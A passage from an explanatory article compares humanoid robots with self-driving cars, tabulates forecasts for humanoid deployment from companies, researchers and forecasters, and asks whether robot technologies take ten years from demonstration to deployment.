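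Google's project became Waymo, which ran robot taxis in 11 cities by 2026. According to Understanding AI, the taxis crash less often than human drivers in the same areas. But nobody can buy a fully self-driving car. Tesla's Full Self-Driving still requires an attentive driver, according to Anews' *Tesla aims to begin Cybercab deliveries to customers by years-end* (2026). Tesla hoped to deliver its first Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, to customers by the end of 2026, but federal regulators were investigating whether the car met safety standards. General Motors closed its robot-taxi company, Cruise, in December 2024, after one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian.

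Waymo's driverless cars also still depend on people. Besides the remote staff who respond to the cars' requests for help, Waymo pays gig workers about $20 for tasks such as closing a door that a passenger left open, according to Brooks. The meaning of "self-driving car" has changed, too. In 2015 people expected a family car that could go anywhere, and a decade later they got a taxi service in certain cities. Brooks expects the meaning of "humanoid" to change in the same way, as makers replace legs with wheels and hands with grippers.

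In some respects, humanoids are easier to put to work than self-driving cars. A robot that drops a shirt can pick it up again, while a car that misses a red light may kill someone. Factories can also fence their robots off from people, which isn't possible with taxis on city streets. And a company can start with a single task. Digit was doing commercial work in 2024, when its makers were still far from a general-purpose robot.

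In other respects, household robots are harder to develop than self-driving cars. A car only has to steer, accelerate and brake without touching anything, while a household robot has to touch things constantly, control far more joints and do many different tasks. Developers of self-driving cars could also start with reliable cars and collect data while people drove them. Tesla has no comparable fleet of robots, so it plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 just to practise tasks, according to Lambert.

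The comparison therefore gives a poor estimate for humanoids as a whole. Robots that do one job behind a fence have already arrived sooner than it would suggest. A robot that can do most chores in most homes may take longer than the ten years since Urmson's promise, because self-driving cars have taken that long to do one task and still haven't reached most places.

### Forecasts for 2027 and later

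Forecasts about humanoids often seem to contradict each other because they concern different things. The table gives the criterion for each forecast and any financial interest the forecaster had.

| Who and when | Criterion | Date | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, October 2026 | Tesla delivers Optimus to other companies | Around the end of 2027 | Runs Tesla |
| Alex Gajewski, 2026 | A robot can assemble copies of itself | In less than two years | Co-founded Pantograph, a robotics laboratory |
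| Wang He, July 2026 | A "ChatGPT moment" for humanoids | End of 2028 | Founded Galbot |
| 112 volunteer forecasters, July 2026 | A general-purpose robot that learns new tasks from video is on sale for under $20,000 | 74% chance before 2030 | Not known |
| Agility, 2026 | 7,000 Digit 5s deployed | 2030 | Sells Digit |
| FEV Consulting, 2025 | About a million humanoids working worldwide | 2035 | Advises robot makers |
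| Rodney Brooks, March 2025 | Deployed robots still far less dexterous than people, and walking humanoids still unsafe near them | Beyond 2036 | Co-founded a company that makes wheeled robots |

Gajewski argues that general-purpose AI models can already plan long tasks, so robots will be able to chain individual movements together as soon as they can perform them reliably. The difficulty lies in the individual movements. Epoch AI still gave low ratings to connecting cables and assembling furniture, and a Tesla engineer named the hand and its custom gears among the parts of Optimus that still needed work. The forecast also doesn't specify how much assembly a robot must do for the forecast to come true, and bolting a finished arm onto a finished body would be a much smaller achievement than wiring a hand.

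Wang's criterion for a "ChatGPT moment" is a success rate of 70% to 80% on tasks a model has never been trained for. China Daily's *Humanoid robots close to 'ChatGPT moment'* (2026) reports that he thinks models trained on enough data could reach it. In RoboColosseum, no policy got above 13% in any category without practice, so reaching 70% to 80% on tasks like those would be a huge gain in about two years. The gain would be smaller on easier tasks, and Wang doesn't say which tasks he means.

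Galbot's robot has shown some ability to adapt, though on a familiar task. At a Shanghai exhibition in July 2026, spectators moved the bread, shifted the kettle and covered the cups with their hands while the robot made breakfast, and it still found everything and finished.

The 74% chance is for the Metaculus question *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning*. Price is no longer much of an obstacle, since Unitree already sells humanoids for well under $20,000. The outcome depends mostly on what counts as learning from video, and Generalist and Skild have already shown models that attempt a short task after one demonstration. A robot could meet this criterion and still be too slow or unreliable to be worth owning, so the 74% doesn't contradict Brooks.

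In another well-known forecast, the expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave 2050 as its median year for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives before 2100. The definition covers only jobs that are mainly non-physical, so a system could meet it without being able to control a robot.

Agility's own plan is ambitious even in the near term. It includes around 800 Digit 5s in 2027, although the company doesn't expect the robot to be generally available until the end of that year. FEV's forecast of a million working robots looks modest by comparison. If humanoid sales tripled every year from 20,000 in 2025, the total sold would pass a million in 2029, although many of the robots sold so far are not working.

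Some company forecasts are hard to believe on numbers alone. Brooks cites the head of a humanoid company who expects robots in 10% of American households, or about 13 million homes, by 2030. Even if worldwide sales tripled every year through 2030 and every robot went to an American home, those homes would have only about 7 million robots.

Brooks's own forecast is harder to score. *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* gives no test for its statement about dexterity, and Brooks has since said that dexterity could improve markedly and still be "pathetic" beside a human hand. The part about safety is easier to check, because Agility wants Digit 5 to work close to people and 1X wants NEO to walk around living rooms. If thousands of such robots worked near people for several years with few injuries, he would seem to be wrong. But he made an exception for "new types of mechanical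 systems", and people could argue about whether NEO's soft body and tendon-like drives qualify.

### Does deployment take ten years?

Brooks wrote in 2024 that he had rarely seen a new technology get into a deployed robot less than ten years after a laboratory demonstration. He explained that engineers need time to learn how well a method works and when it fails before they can leave a robot to work by itself. He offers this as a rule of thumb rather than a count, though it is informed by his experience delivering thousands of robots to factories.

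The answer depends on which demonstration you count from. Berkeley's PR2 folded towels in 2010, about 15 years before DYNA's robots were folding them for paying customers. But SpeedFolding, which folded garments at a speed a business might accept, preceded DYNA's commercial folding by only about three years. Large experiments with learned grasping began in 2015, and Ambi's machines were sorting packages by about 2021. Agility started in 2015, and the first commercial contract for its Digit robot began in 2024. Ten years is a reasonable guess from a first, slow demonstration, but it seems too long from one that is already fast and fairly reliable.

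Larger fleets could shorten the wait. Ten robots need 18 months to gather 30,000 hours of operation, while 10,000 robots need three hours. But a large fleet helps only with faults that occur at random. If a cable works loose after two years of walking, engineers need about two years to discover it, however many robots they have, unless they can wear the part out faster on a test bench.

Ten years after April 2025, when π0.5 tidied three unfamiliar homes, is 2035, which is also Brooks's earliest date for an affordable robot that can get around almost any home. Holson's estimate of at least six years allows for 2032. Both dates are for robots that work mostly by themselves, but a company willing to pay remote operators can put a robot in a home much sooner.

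Changing the economy would take longer still. Brooks writes that technologies such as electricity in the home and container shipping needed more than 50 years of large-scale use to do so. One reason is the number of robots needed. In Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, a forecast of employment in jobs that mostly involve moving things by hand, the professional forecaster Yann Riviere notes that replacing 7 million jobs would take "a lot of robots". Agility hopes to deploy up to 25,000 Digits by 2035. If each of them did the work of four people, they would cover about 1.4% of those jobs.
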